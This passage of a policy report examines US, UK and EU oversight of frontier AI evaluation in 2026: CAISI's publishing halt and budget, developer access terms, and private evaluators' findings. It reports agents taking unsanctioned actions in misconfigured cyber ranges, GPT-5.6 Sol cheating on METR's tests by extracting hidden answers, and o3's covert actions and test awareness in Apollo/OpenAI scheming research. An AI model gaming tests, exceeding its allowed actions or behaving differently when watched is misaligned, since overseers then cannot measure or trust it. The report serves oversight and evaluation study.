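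Model testing can continue without a director, but the work that only a director can do well suffers, such as persuading a developer to hand over a model sooner or telling a cabinet secretary something unwelcome. Burns's removal may also put off future candidates. People who know how to evaluate frontier models have often worked for a developer, and they have now seen the White House remove someone with that background within a week. Nobody has measured this effect, but it probably exists.

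### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to new models. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and share the results with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources.

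The instruction was partly about security and partly about who would be in charge. Officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. The executive order also assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and some officials complained that a new group was taking over work that CAISI already did. A pause might have been sensible for a few weeks while the agencies divided up the work, but five months later ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

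#### The case for secrecy

A detailed public report could help an attacker choose a model and identify which of its safeguards fail. It could also help a foreign government decide which models are worth stealing. If the report described the test closely enough, developers could train their next model on similar tasks, and the score would no longer mean much. These concerns are strongest for tests that use secret knowledge about weapons.

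Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepts much of this in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) agrees that the government can't ignore the theft of American technology or foreign states' attempts to corrupt AI systems, and he welcomes a role for the NSA. But he asks the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its reports have been useful. Researchers outside government build on them, and companies can use CAISI's findings on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to avoid models with serious security flaws.

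Budd's position is more convincing because a government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish the result. AISI keeps its high-risk tasks secret but has told the public how far Mythos Preview got through a simulated network. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes. AISI disclosed that a router fault had let models skip the first stage of its hardest cyber range, which changed what the result meant. If a secret report contained a similar fault, officials might act on it before outsiders had a chance to notice.

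The executive order restricts public reports and, according to Budd, also lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might therefore not hear about a weakness it could have fixed. The NSA has good reasons to tell developers about most such problems, but it also collects foreign intelligence, and unfixed flaws can help it do that.

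#### What the order covered

The ban was not complete. On 17 July, NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI had finished the assessment on 8 July, a month after the Journal's report.

According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI tested for comparison. It seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but this offers limited protection because anyone running it on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

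This information was useful to anyone defending a network. CAISI finished the assessment 22 days after the model's release, and another nine days passed before the assessment was published. Attackers could use the model throughout that time because Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI could not have given defenders any lead time, but it could tell them how serious the problem was.

Other results came out after June. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, in July, and Scale AI published results in October from the chemistry test it had built with CAISI. The simplest explanation is that the order applies to reports on American frontier models, particularly unreleased ones. Officials may instead be approving reports one by one. NIST gave no reason for the exception in its announcement of the GLM-5.2 assessment. The assessment does compare the model with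 American ones, so results for American models are not all barred.

Under either explanation, the public learns more from CAISI about Chinese models than about American ones. This suits a government that wants companies to avoid Chinese products, but it is poorly suited to detecting risks early. American developers make the most capable closed models, and dangerous abilities usually appear in those models first.

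The White House's order that CAISI stop publishing reports on frontier models also contradicts the administration's own budget request. In April, two months before the order, NIST asked Congress for $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models, and promised to publish eight reports on these models in 2027 if it received the full increase.

### Reporting to the White House

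In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. That would have been around the time Burns was removed. By 8 November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the two former officials who spoke to ABC News.

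The administration has a reasonable argument for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the president's staff who decide AI policy. The events of June support that view, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Officials based in the White House might at least take part in the next such decision. Supporters also hope the move will bring CAISI more money.

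Critics told ABC News that officials might change or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced an example, but the concern is reasonable because Cairncross helped stop CAISI's public reports and would now supervise some of its senior staff. If he or Kratsios disliked a finding, the public would be unlikely to hear about it. Congress might not hear about it either, because Kratsios also holds a post that, according to the House Science Committee, allows him to advise the president in confidence.

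The change could also make it less clear who is responsible. CAISI's acting director works at NIST, three of its senior staff would answer to two White House officials, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now coordinates AI policy across the government. The White House science office is too small to check the testing itself, with 33 posts and a budget of $8 million for all of science and technology.

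In the longer version of the same story, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues more broadly that the administration is treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter for officials to decide in secret, pushing aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His point about priorities is fair, though CAISI had focused on hacking and weapons before the move.

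The move could give CAISI more influence but less independence. Published reports would reduce the loss of independence, since they would show what CAISI had found before anyone at the White House discussed it. But officials have brought CAISI closer to political decision-makers while restricting publication, the only way for outsiders to see whether the move had changed its findings.

### Does less money lead to later detection?

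The argument against cutting an evaluator's budget is that with less money, the evaluator runs fewer or shallower tests and so finds dangerous abilities later. The government then has less time to respond, and more people come to harm. Each step sounds plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

#### Fewer or shallower tests

NIST expects more funding to increase the number of reports it publishes on frontier models. It estimates that with the full increase it would publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. NIST has a reason to overstate the difference because it is asking for the money, and the estimate doesn't cover secret tests or the depth of each test.

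How much budget cuts reduce the depth of testing depends on how long each test takes. If CAISI spends the same share of its $15 million on computing as in IFP's estimate, it has about $1 million for computing. At the illustrative token price used earlier, that would pay for running AISI's short hacking problems on about 11 models a year. If each attempt took 1 billion tokens, as some tasks lasting weeks may, CAISI could not finish testing even one model.

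CAISI's budget was probably large enough for serious cyber tests in 2026, if it had the staff to build and interpret them. Once models can work for weeks, a flat budget is effectively a cut, because longer tests cost more. This will happen gradually, and CAISI's managers may not notice when their tests become too short, because a model that runs out of tokens looks much like one that lacks the ability.

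#### Later detection

AISI's study of token budgets shows roughly how long shallow tests could delay detection. The larger budget raised the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14, or by 2.8 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, an evaluator that always used the small budget would first measure a 14-hour horizon about 13 months late. This estimate applies only to hacking and assumes that scores at the small budget keep rising at the same rate, but 13 months is far longer than any lead time governments had in 2026.

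CAISI has not published enough about its token budgets to show whether it has this problem. There is also no known case of it finding a dangerous ability late because it lacked money. In April, Anthropic found the danger first and told the government, and CAISI reportedly tested the model within weeks.

The strongest evidence that CAISI finds less than a better-funded institute comes from the documents that developers publish with their models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The two institutes do similar work, but developers choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form. Even if CAISI did find less, this comparison can't show whether the cause was AISI's larger budget, its larger staff or its more stable position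 within its government.

#### A worse response

The last step is the weakest because earlier detection helps only if someone uses the extra time, as the slow American response to Mythos Preview showed.

Cuts at other agencies may affect detection more than CAISI's budget does. CISA had already lost more than a third of its staff when the executive order made it partly responsible for the classified hacking benchmark, a task that needs scarce experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. The Brennan Center is a critic of the administration, and nobody has shown that the staff losses delayed CISA's work on AI.

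The publication order affects the response more directly than a budget cut would. CAISI can detect dangers as well as before, but fewer people can act on what it finds. A hospital, a bank or a foreign government can't prepare for a finding it never sees. Officials could still warn them privately, but IFP found officials' spring briefings too general even for policymakers.

### Whether authority matters more than money

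Transformer argues that funding CAISI at AISI's level might still leave it unable to do its job. Neither federal officials nor developers have to listen to it, and no law sets out its current responsibilities. These limits explain the events of 2026 well. An extra $70 million would not have saved Burns's job or allowed CAISI to publish, and it probably would not have given the testers a larger role in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

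Britain complicates the argument, because AISI has no legal power over developers either. It has influence partly because ministers and agencies listen to it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the NCSC uses its findings. Some of this depends on personal connections, but AISI also had enough money to hire people whose advice was worth taking. If the US government gave CAISI authority without more experts, CAISI might have little to say on biology or on attacks that take weeks.

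Even with a small budget, CAISI seems to have had less trouble with access than with authority. In announcing CAISI's agreements in May, NIST (2026) reported that developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. AISI had far more money but could not be sure of seeing new models that September, after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold them back.

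A lack of authority probably did CAISI more harm in 2026 than a lack of money. Money is likely to matter more as tests become longer and more expensive. Each problem also makes the other worse, because good researchers are less likely to join or stay at an institute whose findings nobody uses, and officials are less likely to consult an institute that has lost its good researchers.

Much of the evidence that could show whether the cuts slowed detection is missing. An outsider would need to know how many models CAISI tested each month, how long it let them work, and how many technical staff it had at the time. The most useful record would give the dates on which CAISI learned of each dangerous ability, confirmed it and told someone who could act, so that the time between these steps could be compared before and after each cut. CAISI could give Congress these figures in confidence without revealing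 how its tests work.

CAISI and AISI could also test the same open-weight model separately, then compare what each found and how long it took. Both can download such a model on the day of its release, so differences in access would not affect the result. One comparison would not separate the effects of money and expertise, but it would show whether the smaller institute misses things the larger one finds.

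### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The main attempt to strengthen CAISI by law is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

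Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment, saying that no one yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many critical technical experts CAISI could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a higher budget but did not want a dispute over it to endanger the bill.

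Transformer gives a more technical reason for the low figure. Under a House procedural rule, a bill can't allocate more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. As a result, a law meant to strengthen CAISI would authorise less than the $27 million President Trump's own budget had already requested.

CAISI might not receive even the $20 million. Authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much. For 2026 they allowed up to $10 million, and the House committee's figure for 2027 was up to $15 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do something similar to its current work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

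A legal basis would still be useful, because researchers might be more willing to join an institute that is harder to abolish. But a statute can't guarantee that the White House will keep the next director. And if the budget stays at $20 million until 2032, the institute will still have a fixed sum to pay for tests that keep getting longer.

The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. Some members of the House have discussed moving it to a different department. The Department of Energy's national security facilities and its agreement with AI companies on supercomputing would help with the longest and most sensitive tests. But the department has long kept its weapons research secret, so Congress would probably need to require publication by law if it wanted the public to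 see the results.

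## Developer access: what evaluators may see, when and on whose terms

CAISI can test a closed model only if the developer allows it, however much money Congress provides. Developer access is what a developer lets an evaluator use or see: the model, versions without safeguards, its reasoning, its internals, documents and staff. Two evaluators can both say they tested a model before release even if one had a few days with the public version and the other had a month with a version without safeguards and the engineers who trained it. To judge their findings, a reader needs to know what each evaluator could use or see, when access began, how long it lasted and whether the evaluator was free to publish.

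### Depth

| What the evaluator can use | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| The public interface | Can an ordinary user get past the safeguards? |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What could someone do with the model after getting past them? |
| The model's visible reasoning | Did the model notice that it was breaking a rule? |
| Internal activations or weights | Does the model recognise a test without writing that it does? |
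| Documents and staff | Is this the version the company will release, and what happened in training? |

The public interface gives an evaluator the same access most attackers have, so it works well for testing safeguards. Measuring ability through it is harder because when a model refuses a task, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done it.

AISI could read GPT-6 Astra's visible reasoning, the text the model writes while it works through a problem. There, AISI saw that the model sometimes treated a reply as permission even after noting that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only the model's actions might have thought the model had misunderstood the reply.

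But a model doesn't write down everything that affects its behaviour. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, may help reveal what the model doesn't write down. If evaluators can find a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. With access to the weights, they can also briefly train the model on a task it failed. A sharp improvement suggests that the model already had the ability and the first score was too low.

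No test of the model can show whether the developer trained it on questions similar to the evaluator's, or whether managers ignored concerns that staff raised. An evaluator needs access to the developer's documents and staff to find out. Downloading an open-weight model gives an evaluator deep access to the model itself, but not to those documents or staff.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for its evaluations under the AI Act, contains the fullest official list of access levels. The Commission may ask for access through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to the model), internal access, and access to the source code, weights and the computers that host the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. The most it may ask for is "all levels of access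 granted to employees of the provider". According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators similar access, and Anthropic plans to give them desks, badges and company laptops.

### Timing, duration and publication

An evaluator who sees a model during training can warn the developer while the model is still easy to change, but the finding may not hold for the finished version. Testing just before release covers a model closer to the one the public will get, but leaves the least time to fix problems. After release, evaluators can study how people use the model, but by then anyone able to misuse the public version can already do so.

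How much testing an evaluator can do depends on how fast the developer lets it run the model. At the larger token budget, AISI's set of short hacking tasks would use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. Finishing them in 30 days would require processing about 6,800 tokens a second continuously. If the developer capped the rate at 1,000 a second, the same tests would take 205 days. An agreement that promises a month of access but doesn't mention speed could therefore leave the evaluator with too little time to finish its tests. The Commission's rules address this by allowing the Commission to set minimum requirements for performance, delay and throughput (the volume the system handles in a given time).

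A short access period also suits running existing tests better than building new ones. A month may be plenty for running tests, but AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. If an evaluator first learns of a new kind of ability when the model arrives, it will probably not have a good test for it before release.

The right to publish matters most when the result is bad for the developer. An evaluator that needs the developer's consent may be able to publish favorable results quickly but need long discussions before it can publish unfavorable ones. Governments can also restrict publication, as the White House did when it told CAISI to pause its public reports.

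### The voluntary American agreements

The US institute made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

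On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Meta is not among the five companies with agreements. By that month it had also not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to Christoph.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total includes tests done after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI's work gave anyone time to act before a model was released.

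NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons specialist can ask a model about the step at which attackers usually fail without revealing to outsiders which step that is.

CAISI can draw some of these specialists from other agencies. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government who give regular feedback. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part in the tests. This is a large gain for an institute with fewer than 70 staff, but it depends on agencies being willing to lend people they need themselves.

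### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a second voluntary route, run mainly by the security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The public release may come later still, so defenders could have more than 30 days.

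Some in the industry had pushed for only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Developers also got terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and a clause saying the order's testing provisions may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

The order addresses part of what went wrong in April, when CISA waited two months for Mythos Preview. It instructs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

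A classified benchmark determines which models the framework covers, and it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements if the developer agreed.

A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the role of the NSA, which helps to write the benchmark and whose director then decides which models meet it. Outsiders can't catch errors, and developers, who can't examine the test or check that the NSA treats competitors alike, may decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble. The proposal recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests while the NSA keeps the final decision. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year.

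The criticism of the NSA's double role is sound. But developers may not stay away, because they have reasons to cooperate that don't appear in the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. A company that saw this might well want the government's support before a launch.

### The EU's power to demand access

In the EU, access was also voluntary until the summer of 2026. The broadcaster KFGO reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model in May, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to compel both companies to provide access.

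The AI Office normally starts with documents. If the information a company supplies is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the request for access must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, a deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

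A company that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph put the maximum fine for refusals at 1%, which conflicts with the text of the law.

A fine might come too late to prevent harm. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs both a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, so high capability alone isn't enough.

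The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of its tests. This keeps the questions secret, so it is harder for the developer to prepare its next model for them. After the incidents in July, though, the rule looks riskier than it probably did when officials drafted it. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing on the internet. With logging off, nobody at the company can raise the alarm, so the Commission's own monitoring would have to be very good.

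#### The first requests

The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

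The Commission can fine a model provider that ignores one of these letters, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of safety incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since.

All of these were requests for information, and none is known to have led to a compulsory evaluation by the end of November. That month three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their test results.

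An office with such a small safety unit is sensible to start with questions, and the answers should show where a test is worth the effort. But AISI and CAISI, the public evaluators that have so far tested many frontier models before release, can't compel anyone.

### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would make access compulsory in the United States too. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the NSA and other agencies. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, and information about training, safety tests and release plans, before the first release and before releasing a substantially modified version.

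The NSA would look for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which is more than the executive order's benchmark covers. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

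The deadline protects companies from an agency that never finishes its review. It also means that an understaffed NSA would let models through without a proper review, perhaps several at once if developers launched at the same time. If the 30 days started when a developer notified the government, a slow or incomplete handover could use up most of them. The 30-day period should start only when the NSA has working access that is fast enough for its tests.

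The bill went to two House committees. Because it came late in the session, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, Gottheimer would have to introduce it again.

### Who may refuse

| Arrangement | May the developer refuse? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's access | Yes | No penalty, and no duty to tell Parliament |
| CAISI's agreements | Yes | No legal penalty |
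| Executive order of June 2026 | Yes | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | Not after a formal request | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | No, for covered models | The developer generally could not release the model |

One government can also obstruct another's access to models. In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. As written, the June export controls also applied to foreign governments' testers. A developer could one day face an EU demand for access and a US order to refuse it. The threat of an EU fine might not persuade the developer to grant access, since the company could instead keep the model off the European market.

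### Anthropic's halt of external cyber evaluations

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on 23 July 2026, after the three break-ins during misconfigured tests. It disclosed the break-ins about a week later (Fortune, 2026) and has since lifted the halt.

The halt is a hard case for voluntary access because Anthropic had a good reason for it. More tests in faulty environments could have harmed more outsiders, and AISI paused its own riskiest cyber tests after its incident that month. But the halt came when governments most needed to know how these models behaved in cyber tests, and none could have required Anthropic to continue. The EU's powers did not apply for another ten days.

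The halt may not have covered every evaluator. AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July, when agents took the unsanctioned actions that AISI later disclosed. Either Anthropic had exempted AISI or the halt had not yet taken effect there. If Anthropic had stopped those runs, it would probably have prevented most of the incident, since Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

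So a developer may withdraw access for a legitimate reason rather than to obstruct the evaluation. But a developer unhappy with an evaluator's findings could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Agreements could reduce this problem by stating in advance what justifies a halt, who must be told and what has to happen before tests resume. They could also exempt tests in sealed government facilities, where a model cannot reach the internet.

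A halt of a few weeks does little harm if it affects models that evaluators have already tested. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can handle grows by about 16% a month. A halt just before a new model launches would do much more harm, because it could take up all the time the government has for testing.

### Why developers limit access, and a technical answer

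Security is the developers' strongest argument for limiting access. Every person or organisation given access is another possible source of a leak, and in April unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside supplier. But this is mainly a reason to keep the weights on the developer's own computers, where an evaluator can study weights and activations under supervision without taking a copy.

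Developers also worry about trade secrets. A model's full reasoning can help a competitor train its own model, and source code and training documents reveal even more. This worry is reasonable because some evaluators work for several developers or might later join one. Confidentiality terms help, as long as they protect technical details and don't prevent an evaluator from publishing a finding that a model is dangerous.

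The time evaluation takes is a weaker argument. A month's delay can cost a company a great deal if a competitor launches first, but evaluators could do much of their work while the company is still training the model and preparing the release. They would then need only a short final check to confirm that the results still held.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A government that sends test questions about weapons to a developer's servers has to trust the company not to read them. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

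One way to test a model without showing the developer the questions or giving the evaluator a copy of the model is to use a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner can't normally look into. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. Before either side releases its key, the hardware produces a signed record of the software running inside, so both can check that it is the program they agreed on. The test then runs, and only the agreed results come out. If the developer has also published a digital fingerprint of the model it plans to release, the evaluator can confirm that it tested the same one.

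An enclave works best for a finished test with a clear score. Much of an evaluator's work involves reading long transcripts to find out why a model failed, and then changing the test. If only a score leaves the enclave, nobody will notice a fault like the router mistake in Zero Energy, but full transcripts may reveal the secrets the enclave was meant to protect. Running the largest models in an enclave is also technically difficult, and researchers have broken the protections of commercial enclaves. Enclaves could remove a good reason for refusing access, but a developer that doesn't want outside testers could still refuse.

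### Open-weight models

An evaluator needs no agreement or enclave to study an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. Without asking the developer, the evaluator can study the model's activations, train it further, remove its safeguards and publish the results, all while keeping its test questions on its own computers. But it needs enough computing power to run the model, and it gets no access to the developer's staff or internal documents.

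Timing is the main drawback, since the evaluator usually gets the model on the same day as everyone else, as happened with GLM-5.2.

Open weights allow CAISI to test Chinese models. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, after testing several earlier DeepSeek models. If a Chinese developer kept its best model closed, CAISI could probably test it only through the public interface, with the safeguards on, and every question would go to the company's servers. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models could therefore underestimate the Chinese frontier, because the models Chinese companies release openly may be weaker than their best ones.

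An evaluator who tests downloaded weights also can't see how the company runs its own online service, including what it does with customers' data. The service may have extra filters or run a different model under the same name. For a hospital deciding whether to use a Chinese chatbot, these things may matter more than the model's score on hacking tests.

Congress could accidentally make such tests harder. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Unless the final law exempts evaluators, CAISI could be barred from using its own computers to run the only advanced Chinese models it can examine in depth.

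## What private evaluators can do and what they have found

Private evaluators need a developer's permission, as CAISI does. In 2026, though, OpenAI and Anthropic let a few of them read internal logs, question researchers and work in the companies' offices. METR and Apollo Research, which got the most access, send small teams, and their tests have several of the weaknesses that AISI found in its own.

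### Who tests what

METR tests autonomy, meaning how much a model can do without human help and whether it could use that ability to escape its developer's control. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with AISI and gives the EU AI Office technical help. METR takes no payment for assessing risks but accepts free use of the models.

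Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Irregular, a security company, builds hacking tests. It was Anthropic's partner on the misconfigured tests that let models reach real systems, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

SecureBio tests AI models' biological knowledge. At Anthropic, it carries out narrow reviews and needs the company's approval before publishing anything, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Scale AI mostly builds tests, for governments as well as companies.

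METR and Apollo Research usually put a handful of people on a project. Each one's largest placement inside a developer is a team of six. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has fewer than 67 staff in total, but these public bodies have to cover every important model, do research and advise officials. Six people who spend months on one company could learn more about it than a government team that gets a few weeks with each new model.

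### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on software tasks of different lengths. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

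In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's full reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its trial submissions also included code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark its work.

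The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which METR can't know. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from 13 hours to almost six years of full-time work. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

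Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect would have counted as success. That figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

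After its own test failed, METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on data from the company METR was evaluating.

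#### Too few long tasks

METR would have struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol precisely even if the model had never cheated. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and only five take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model succeeds at most of those five, its time horizon is beyond the range the tasks cover, and METR has to extrapolate to estimate it.

The formula shows why such estimates are unreliable. With k set to 1, a model that succeeds at 94% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 250 hours, while one that succeeds at 97% has a horizon of about 520 hours. If METR ran each of its five longest tasks six times, a single extra success would raise the success rate by about three percentage points, enough to double the estimate. METR's real curve draws on all its tasks and k need not be 1, but any estimate far beyond the longest tasks is similarly sensitive to a few results.

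Private evaluators run out of hard tests, as AISI did when Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest hacking tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. Timing three experts on one 40-hour task requires 120 hours of skilled work.

### Models that recognise tests

Longer tasks won't help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training designed to stop models from scheming. They taught models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, about 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time after it.

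Part of that improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers varied how aware the model was of being tested, it took fewer covert actions the more aware it was. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

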